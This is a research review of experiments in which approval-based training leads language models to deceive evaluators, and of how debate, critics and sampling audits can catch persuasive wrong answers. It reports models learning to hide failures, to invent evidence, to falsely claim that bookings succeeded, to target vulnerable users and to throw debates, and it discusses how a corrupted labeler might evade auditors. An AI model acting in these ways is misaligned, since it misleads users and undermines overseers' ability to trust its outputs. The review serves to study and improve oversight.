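Training on approval can teach an AI to mislead even sensible evaluators if they see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case. Let G be the true value of the AI's behavior and G_obs the value an evaluator would estimate from what is visible. Training on the evaluator's comparisons maximizes G_obs, and the overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G). Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the resulting behavior is worse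 than the best available, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the overestimation error is larger than it would be if the AI behaved in the best way. Overjustification means that the AI gives up some real value to make a better impression. In their example, an AI that installs software learns to hide error messages because an evaluator who sees no error assumes that the installation worked.

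### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words and argued for its choice. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were first trained to imitate examples and then trained with reinforcement learning.

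For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this reward approximated how they checked programs. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between different people's judgments (0.63) and above the correlation between true correctness and human judgments (0.49).

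The researchers then hired 35 people with close-reading experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had already dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, including readers who simply agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and saw the passage beside the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and the researchers paid more for correct judgments.

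| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors with the trained model, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

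The scoring partly explains why the 58.5 percent error rate is worse than a coin toss. Evaluators could say they were unsure, and the researchers counted this as a rejection, so unsure evaluators were marked wrong when the answer was right. The false acceptance rates are also somewhat noisy, since the same starting model had a rate of 41.0 percent in one reading comparison and 46.7 percent in the other. The increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger than that difference.

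The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only from questions that both models got wrong. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so both models were defending the same wrong answer, and the increase of about 24 points must come from the arguments. Explanations added much less in earlier experiments, five to eight points, but those experiments compared an explanation with none, while this one compares a trained model's argument with a weak one. Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, which may have made readers suspicious.

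After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant, even when the model had invented it. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed evaluators' own tests more often, so a programmer could check carefully and still accept one. Much as in the credit-card case, passing the evaluator's checks did not show that the answer was correct.

### The control and the probe

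Reinforcement learning might make a model more convincing whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained other copies of the models on R*, so that only correct answers earned a reward. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with R_train. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded them, and readers often said they were unsure. These results suggest that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

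Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Other researchers had used a probe to detect a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect. On the model trained for approval, the best of many versions of the probe did little better than chance.

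The difference makes sense if the trigger switches the sleeper agent between two states, because a probe can detect the switch. A model that is mistaken or guessing may be in the same state as when it is right. A probe might therefore expose a labeler with a hidden trigger, but a negative result would be weak evidence that ordinary training had not made a labeler biased or glib.

### The re-examination

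Wen and colleagues present their set-up as standard practice, which made the result alarming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description. They had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback, but noticed odd behavior when they reran the code. Their report appeared in 2026 on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference.

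They found two serious problems in the reading task. During training, the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the missing passage.

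The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it. This left the model little to learn except persuasiveness, as in the middle column of the table of invented figures. In the rerun, the trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. The original model, before reinforcement learning, already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

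Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with a fall from about 52 to about 50 percent in the original experiment. The training reward also rose, so the model was now earning reward partly by answering correctly.

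A further run kept the newer model and the reasoning step but brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the run did not meet the paper's definition of reward hacking. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the two information problems entirely explain the original reward hacking, since it disappeared while both problems were still present. The definition is also narrower than the argument requires, because a model that guesses and argues well would still mislead people if approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

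The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check. They did not retrain the programming model to test this.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model by design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. They added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help telling good arguments from bad, and that the paper never describes leaving out the passage as deliberate.

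The reply is partly convincing, because nobody can read 4,000 words in three minutes, and a reward based on hurried human judgments would check correctness poorly. But someone who can search the passage for a quotation has more information than a reward model that never received the passage. Wen and colleagues defended the shortened passages by replying that popular training software often cuts texts off, and that many companies outside the leading laboratories may still have this problem. Still, a developer who wanted right answers would try to avoid training a model mostly on questions it could not answer.

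The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups, on a tight academic budget, and changed several things at once. They also recruited no human evaluators. The repaired model was right far more often, but 28 percent of its answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. The false acceptance rate could have risen along with accuracy, as it does in the last column of the invented figures.

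### What remains of the result

The claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people is now much weaker. In the one repaired set-up, training taught the model to answer correctly, and the size of the original effect was probably due largely to how little information the model and the reward model had. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in a normal training run.

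The faults in the code help explain why the model argued for wrong answers, but they do not change how often people accepted those arguments. The evaluators had the full passage, real arguments to judge and a financial incentive to answer correctly. Training on approval can therefore produce arguments for wrong answers that motivated readers accept about two thirds of the time, at least when the model has little chance of earning its reward by answering correctly.

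### Training on feedback from simulated users and AI judges

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) helps separate what the model knows from what the evaluator can see. It compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction, using a shopping assistant that had private information about products while the user could see only the price. When the assistant did not know whether a product had the feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When its information said the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

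The second increase bears on the dispute over the reading task. The model had access to the truth, but training still taught it to say something else because the user could not tell. Giving the model enough information therefore does not solve the problem if the evaluator lacks that information. Liang and colleagues also found that the model's internal estimate of the truth changed less than its statements did, so it had become indifferent to the truth more than confused about it. They report that training made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. The credit-card rationale is paltering if the labeler means to mislead.

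Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, only 2 percent of users responded well to harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize those users from their background information and to behave properly with everyone else. Using AI judges to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

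Carroll co-led that study and also co-wrote the criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The two positions are consistent because the criticism distinguishes user feedback from feedback by paid annotators, who have instructions and time to check. Auditors fall somewhere between the two groups, since they have guidelines but, like users, see a finished product and may be unable to verify it.

In most of these experiments the model could choose what to claim. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) fixed the conclusion in advance, which is closer to the position of a labeler with a corrupted verdict. It used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had to argue for conviction from a list of evidence to a larger model playing the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in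 the juror's stated probability of conviction.

With a juror who began at 10 percent, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two prosecutor models. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Only some of this was deliberate in any sense. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the models often said yes, and they got worse at this test during training. However, a fixed version of the model recognized the later inventions more easily than the early ones. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, who can see both answers and check whether a rationale describes them accurately.

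Wei and colleagues cut the number of misleading and coercive tactics by more than half by penalizing them, but the prosecutor's persuasiveness then grew by only about a quarter. Models taught to recognize invented claims did so almost perfectly but used such tactics about as often as before. The juror was an AI model, as was the judge that counted the tactics, so human jurors might have responded differently.

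*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern with simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training that increased sales by 6.3 percent also increased deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models did this even when the researchers told them to stay truthful.

A model that learns to persuade one AI judge can also persuade others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the approval of a small AI judge that reasoned before it scored. The model learned to produce outputs that did not do what users had asked but still got high scores from that judge, from a much larger one, and from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. On creative writing, it won about 90 percent of comparisons with Gemini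 2.0 Flash. Adding a second AI judge is therefore a doubtful safeguard against a model trained on the first one's approval. The study did not test the outputs on people, who would probably have noticed that they were not answers.

### Evidence from real audiences and ordinary training

Two large experiments on political persuasion measured how such training affects people, and their results conflict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about political issues. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change a person's opinion, then had the AI generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to change it most. For open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from about 6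 points to about 9. For commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, so choosing the best one helped less. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments made it almost no more persuasive. The study's 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on the pairs added only 0.03.

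This null result is weak evidence that training on approval is harmless. The preference pairs came from an existing dataset, so the model never received feedback on its own arguments and could not learn which ones worked. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than a neutral text, which suggests that the experiment was not very sensitive. Neither study provides much direct evidence about audits, since political opinions cannot be checked against correct answers and auditors start out less attached to a label than voters are to a party.

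Ordinary preference training does not reliably make models more eager to please either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each training stage of three open models. Across three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which the models imitated example answers.

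This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, which predicts an increase in sycophancy only when the reward favors it. They found that their reward models often favored agreement with a user's false belief, and that the model's behavior then moved in the predicted direction. The effect of preference training therefore depends more on the data and the reward than on which method is used. Sycophancy is also a different fault from arguing well for a wrong answer, so the findings of Yang and colleagues are only indirect evidence against those of Wen and colleagues.

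### If a labeler's reward depended on passing audits

No labeler in these experiments was trained on its auditors' decisions, so any claim about the effect of such training is an inference. It depends on how closely the labeler's position resembles that of the models above.

The same three rewards apply to the labeler. R* is whether the label is right, R_human is whether the auditor accepts it, and R_train is whatever score the team derives from past audits. The labeler usually has the whole prompt and both answers, so on many pairs it could earn the reward by labeling correctly. On those pairs it is in a similar position to the repaired reading model, and training on audit results should improve its labels.

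On other pairs, the labeler cannot gain acceptance by correcting its label. If it follows a corrupted rubric or has a hidden bias that training does not remove, its verdict on the credit-card pair will stay wrong, and only a more convincing rationale can get the label accepted. It is then in a position like that of the prosecutor who must always argue for conviction, or the reading model that could not see the passage. If the auditor cannot check the answer either, a right label may be accepted no more often than a wrong one. Training on acceptance should then favor persuasive rationales, and the reading experiment suggests how much acceptance of wrong labels might rise in a bad case.

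A team could create this pressure without training the labeler, by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose labels auditors reject least often. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies whatever trait correlates with high scores, much as training does, and the same logic applies to picking among prompts. If the prompts produce equally accurate labels, the team will tend to keep the one that produces the most convincing rationales. The pressure is weaker if auditors decide before they read the rationale, because the rationale then can't influence their decision. A team creates no such pressure if it uses the audit results only to discard rejected labels, not to choose or adjust the labeler.

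## What debate experiments show about persuasive wrong arguments

Research on debate between AI models provides further evidence on how often people accept a well-argued wrong answer. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong and a person decides whether to accept it. That person is in much the same position as an auditor.

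### How consultancy and debate work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, which runs as follows:

1. A judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. The researchers assign one answer to a consultant, picking the wrong one half the time.
3. The consultant argues for that answer, whether or not it is right.
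4. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies, usually for a few rounds.
5. The judge chooses an answer.

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a judge chooses between them. The debaters usually write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then respond to each other in later rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018. It depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

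In the credit-card case, a consultant defending Answer B could use the labeler's rationale word for word. In a debate, an opponent could reply that following Answer B would cost the user about $1,000 in the first year, and the judge would then know what to check.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model exploits this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. An auditor who reads one labeler's rationale is also in this position, except that the auditor cannot ask the labeler anything.

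### One adviser or two

Michael and colleagues ran an experiment in which most of the debaters, consultants and judges were people. The 19 participants, mostly students on New York University's debate team, answered questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the difference disappeared, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at either deceiving or refuting.

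Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference with AI advisers. They used the same kind of stories and quotations. GPT-4-Turbo made the arguments, and 21 human judges answered 47 questions.

| What the judge received | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
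| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Consultancy helped people overall, since half the consultants were defending the right answer. People still judged wrongly in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. The researchers read the transcripts of all these cases to find out why. A wrong judgment could have more than one cause.

In 74 percent of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided passages that would have proved them wrong. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In only 14 percent of the errors, the judge went along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

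These figures give a rough false acceptance rate. For every 100 consultants, about 50 defended a wrong answer and judges made 22 errors. If all 22 errors involved a consultant defending a wrong answer, judges accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers. At least 74 percent of the errors involved one, so the rate was at least about 33 percent. In debates, judges chose the wrong answer 12 percent of the time.

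Debates, by contrast, mostly failed because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, which happened in 67 percent of the wrong debate judgments. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern among human debaters. They attributed 52 percent of consultancy errors to consultants who obscured the evidence, and 46 percent of debate errors to an honest debater who missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

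### What happens as arguments become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive through best-of-N selection, which requires no training. The model wrote N versions of an argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. The second model had not read the story, so it could not check whether the arguments were true. The human judges saw arguments each chosen from 16 versions.

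With AI judges, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Part of the result for consultants is arithmetic. Let R be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a consultant, and W the share of wrong answers, which is the false acceptance rate. Then

persuasiveness = (R + W) / 2

accuracy = (R + 1 − W) / 2

Suppose a consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, and a judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Persuasiveness and accuracy are then both 70 percent. If selection raises the acceptance rates to 96 and 76 percent, persuasiveness rises to 86 percent but accuracy falls to 60 percent. Because the judge already accepted most right answers, further persuasion mainly increases acceptance of wrong ones. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is 50 percent,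 the same as chance. Debates have no such limit, because one debater's gain is the other's loss, and accuracy rises whenever the debater with the right answer gains more.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the AI judge in this test agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. By the formulas above, it could not have been more than 60 percent accurate. Because it accepted nearly everything, it is a poor stand-in for a careful auditor. There is less human evidence for the trend. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker models on people and found them less persuasive as consultants and less helpful as debaters than GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions were different.

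Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to persuade a judge, rather than selecting the best of its arguments. They first retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments so that it would not agree with consultants by default. Training raised the model's win rate in consultancies from 36 percent to about half, with no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. Training the model for debate made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. Persuasive consultants therefore do not always make a judge less accurate, at least if the judge has learned to expect wrong answers.

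The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants appeared to quote less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Across stages of training, the debaters' success with GPT-4o and their success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The researchers concluded that the consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge.

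If that carried over to audits, a labeler tuned on one group of auditors would be less convincing to another. But the consultants' success varied over a narrower range than the debaters', which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Liu, Yu and colleagues found, in contrast, that outputs trained to get high scores from one small AI judge also got high scores from others. Nobody has run either test with human auditors.

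The same study helps explain why debate works better. The judge was right 68 percent of the time after reading one consultant's case, and 72 percent when it read a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged its verdicts. Reading both consultants together raised accuracy to 75 percent, and a full debate raised it to 77 percent. Most of the gain came from having a case for each answer, and rebuttals added little. This bears on whether to show auditors written arguments for both answers.

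### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments knew almost nothing about the question beforehand, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people had firm views. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

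The fall is six sessions out of 448, too few to distinguish from no change. But the average combines two large opposing effects, which can be separated using the paper's counts.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer raised the false acceptance rate from 39 to 63 percent, close to the 65 to 70 percent that Wen and colleagues measured after training a model on approval. Of the 140 judges' verdicts that were right before such a consultant argued against them, half were wrong afterwards.

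The two effects nearly cancel only because the consultant was wrong about half the time. If the consultant had been right 95 percent of the time and the effects had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by nearly 20 points, while the catch rate would have fallen by 24 points.

People who were right but unsure were the easiest to mislead, as in Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students. Judges who began with the right answer but low confidence abandoned it in 41 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. Among those with high confidence, the figures were 27 and 13 percent.

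*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and used the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 to make the arguments. In the human experiments, which included 507 decisions, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with consultancy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

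These results support debate less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, so few that the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were only moderately more accurate than if they had guessed at random.

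The results for AI judges varied by model. When the researchers had not instructed the judges to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Several of the larger models were already right at least 85 percent of the time, so they had less room to improve. A team that replaces its human auditors with a cheaper model therefore can't assume that debate will help that model.

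### Whether consultancy is an unfairly weak comparison

Consultants have to defend the wrong answer half the time, but a real labeler chooses its own verdict and is usually right. Debate may therefore look better than consultancy partly because of this requirement. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline in their own experiments for this reason.

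*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend. Roger argued that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, if training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Khan, who had led the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, disagreed in a comment. He wrote that a judge who lacks expertise and hears only one side will struggle to tell truth from lies. As an example, he said he could produce plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw the two arguments together could accept only one.

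Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, in which a consultant chooses an answer and argues for it, with AI judges on nine sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, coding and science. The judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, the judges accepted somewhat fewer right choices and far fewer wrong ones.

The objection therefore holds for overall accuracy but only weakly for the false acceptance rate, because a model that chooses its own answers will produce fewer wrong arguments but not necessarily weaker ones.

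Assigning models a side to defend may make wrong arguments look weaker than they would be in practice. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, and reduced the problem by assigning the most plausible wrong answer to each question. A labeler that judges its wrong verdict to be correct has no reason to concede.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as the baseline for debate. In the baseline, one model solved programming problems or abstract grid puzzles and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model served as a critic and could agree or disagree. The judge could also see the whole problem and the proposed answer, as an auditor can.

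The critic significantly helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, it cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's remarks instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one of these pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a second opinion can evidently replace a judge's own checking instead of prompting it. The same could happen to a busy auditor.

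### How closely a label audit resembles consultancy

The biggest difference between these judges and an auditor is access to the evidence. Judges in the story experiments could not read the story, and most of their errors in consultancy arose because the consultant withheld a passage. An auditor has the user's question and both answers, so a labeler cannot hide any part of them. In the credit-card case, the question includes both interest rates, so the rationale can only distract the auditor from them.

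The story experiment's rate of 33 to 44 percent is therefore probably too high for labels that an auditor can check against the text. It is more relevant when the deciding fact is not in the text, as when the choice between two medical answers depends on a drug interaction that neither mentions. The COVID-19 experiment resembles that case, because judges knew the claim but could not easily verify it.

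Khan and colleagues also varied what the advisers could offer an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when the advisers could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to genuine quotations made wrong answers easier to defend. Many rationales consist of argument alone.

An auditor cannot question a rationale, but this limit probably matters less than it seems. Human judges in the story experiment asked for the missing evidence and often failed to get it, and in a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting the judge ask questions. With AI judges, however, consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive over more rounds of questions.

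Consultants also had more room to persuade. Khan and colleagues allowed them 900 words over three rounds, and each task in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. A three-sentence rationale is less likely to overturn a firm opinion, but an auditor who spends a minute on each label may not have formed one.

Finally, a consultant is wrong far more often than most labelers. Arnesen and colleagues had to train their judge to treat a consultant as no more likely to be right than wrong. Auditors usually have good reason to trust the labeler more than that.

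### If both debaters share the labeler's corruption

Debate could help an audit by having a model argue against each label. The cheapest opponent would be another copy of the labeler, and nearly all the experiments with AI advisers used the same model for both debaters. But if the labeler is corrupted, a copy of it probably is too.

Assigning the sides solves part of the problem. A labeler that overvalues detailed plans would still have to defend Answer A if told to, and it might well mention the interest. But a model trying to get bad financial advice approved could lose on purpose by leaving the interest out. The auditor would see only a weak argument for Answer A, and weak arguments for right answers were common in the story debates even though no debater was trying to lose. Khan and colleagues warn that their models had been trained in ways that favor honesty, so debate might not work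 with deceptive models.

A critic that is free to agree has a further weakness, because it may share the labeler's blind spots. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, critics' mistakes consisted mostly of endorsing wrong answers rather than inventing faults in right ones. Suppose a critic objects to a share s of the wrong labels, and auditors catch a share c₁ of the labels it objects to and c₂ of the labels it endorses. Then

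catch rate = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₂

In a hypothetical example, auditors working without a critic catch 60 percent of wrong labels. They catch 85 percent when a critic objects to the label and 45 percent when it endorses the label. An independent critic that objects to 80 percent of the wrong labels raises the overall catch rate to 77 percent. A critic that shares the labeler's bias and objects to only 20 percent lowers it to 53 percent, which is worse than having no critic. With these figures, a critic improves the catch rate only if it objects to more than 37.5 percent of the wrong labels.

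Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, come closest to testing shared corruption. They trained one model both to solve math problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver received more reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it. In one version, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion.

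At first, the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. As training continued, the reward for winning overrode the solver's instructions, and its best accuracy roughly matched that of debates without such instructions. The critic, however, kept inventing errors, and the judge often believed it, which made the judge's verdicts worse.

This is encouraging for debate as a training method but less so for an audit. A team that asks a compromised model to criticize its own labels, without training it to win, would be in the same position as the researchers at the start, when the critic let obvious errors through. The researchers also call instructions a relatively mild test, because an aim acquired in training could be harder to override.

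In early runs without a word limit, critics rewarded for winning wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. An auditor with the same bias would reject many correct labels.

A critic from another developer is less likely to share a hidden aim or a bias from training, but it may still use the same rubric. If someone has edited the rubric to favor detailed plans and the team gives it to both models, the critic may endorse Answer B for the same reason as the labeler. Similarly, adding judges with the same rubric did little to help in Ding and colleagues' study. To have a good chance of bringing up the interest, the critic would need to judge the two answers from the user's question, without the rubric.

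## What an audit can conclude when the catch rate falls

Simple probability shows how far persuasive rationales weaken what an audit can tell a team about the labels that nobody reads.

### How often an audit catches nothing

Let p be the share of labels that are corrupted, c the catch rate and n the number of labels in a random sample. Each draw produces a catch with probability pc, because the label has to be corrupted and the auditor has to reject it. If the draws are independent, the chance that the whole audit catches nothing is

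(1 − pc)^n

Veterinary scientists use the same reasoning to decide whether a country is free of a cattle disease (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). They cannot test every animal, and their tests miss some infected ones.

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers caught 59 percent of wrong answers before the model was trained for approval and 34.9 percent afterwards. The table uses these two catch rates as an illustration. It assumes that 1 percent of labels are corrupted, except in the last row.

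| | Catch rate 59% | Catch rate 34.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an audit of 300 labels catches nothing | 17% | 35% |
| Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch | 507 | 857 |
| Corruption rate that 300 labels without a catch can rule out, with 95% confidence | 1.7% or more | 2.8% or more |

The last row shows the upper limit that a clean audit can place on corruption, which is never zero. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, a team that assumed the higher catch rate would report that fewer than 1,700 were corrupted, when its evidence supported only the claim that fewer than 2,800 were.

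If the catch rate is zero, a clean audit gives no evidence about the defect rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated check on their company's food-ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the AI judge's quality scores. No statistical correction could have recovered the true defect rate from its result, because it would have reported zero defects whether the conversations were good or bad.

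### False alarms

Auditors also reject, or flag, some correct labels. If they flag 10 percent of correct labels and 1 percent of all labels are corrupted, an audit of 300 labels produces about 30 false flags and one or two true ones. About one flag in 18 is real at the higher catch rate, and about one in 29 at the lower rate. An audit with no corrupted labels would also produce about 30 flags, so a flag means little until someone determines whether the label is wrong.

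A team could skip that work and ask only whether it has more flags than it should. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* takes this approach to tapeworm infection. To be 99 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of people are infected, it requires fewer than 15 positive tests among 500 people. The limit depends on the false alarm rate, so a team that overestimates that rate will set the limit too high and dismiss real cases as false alarms.

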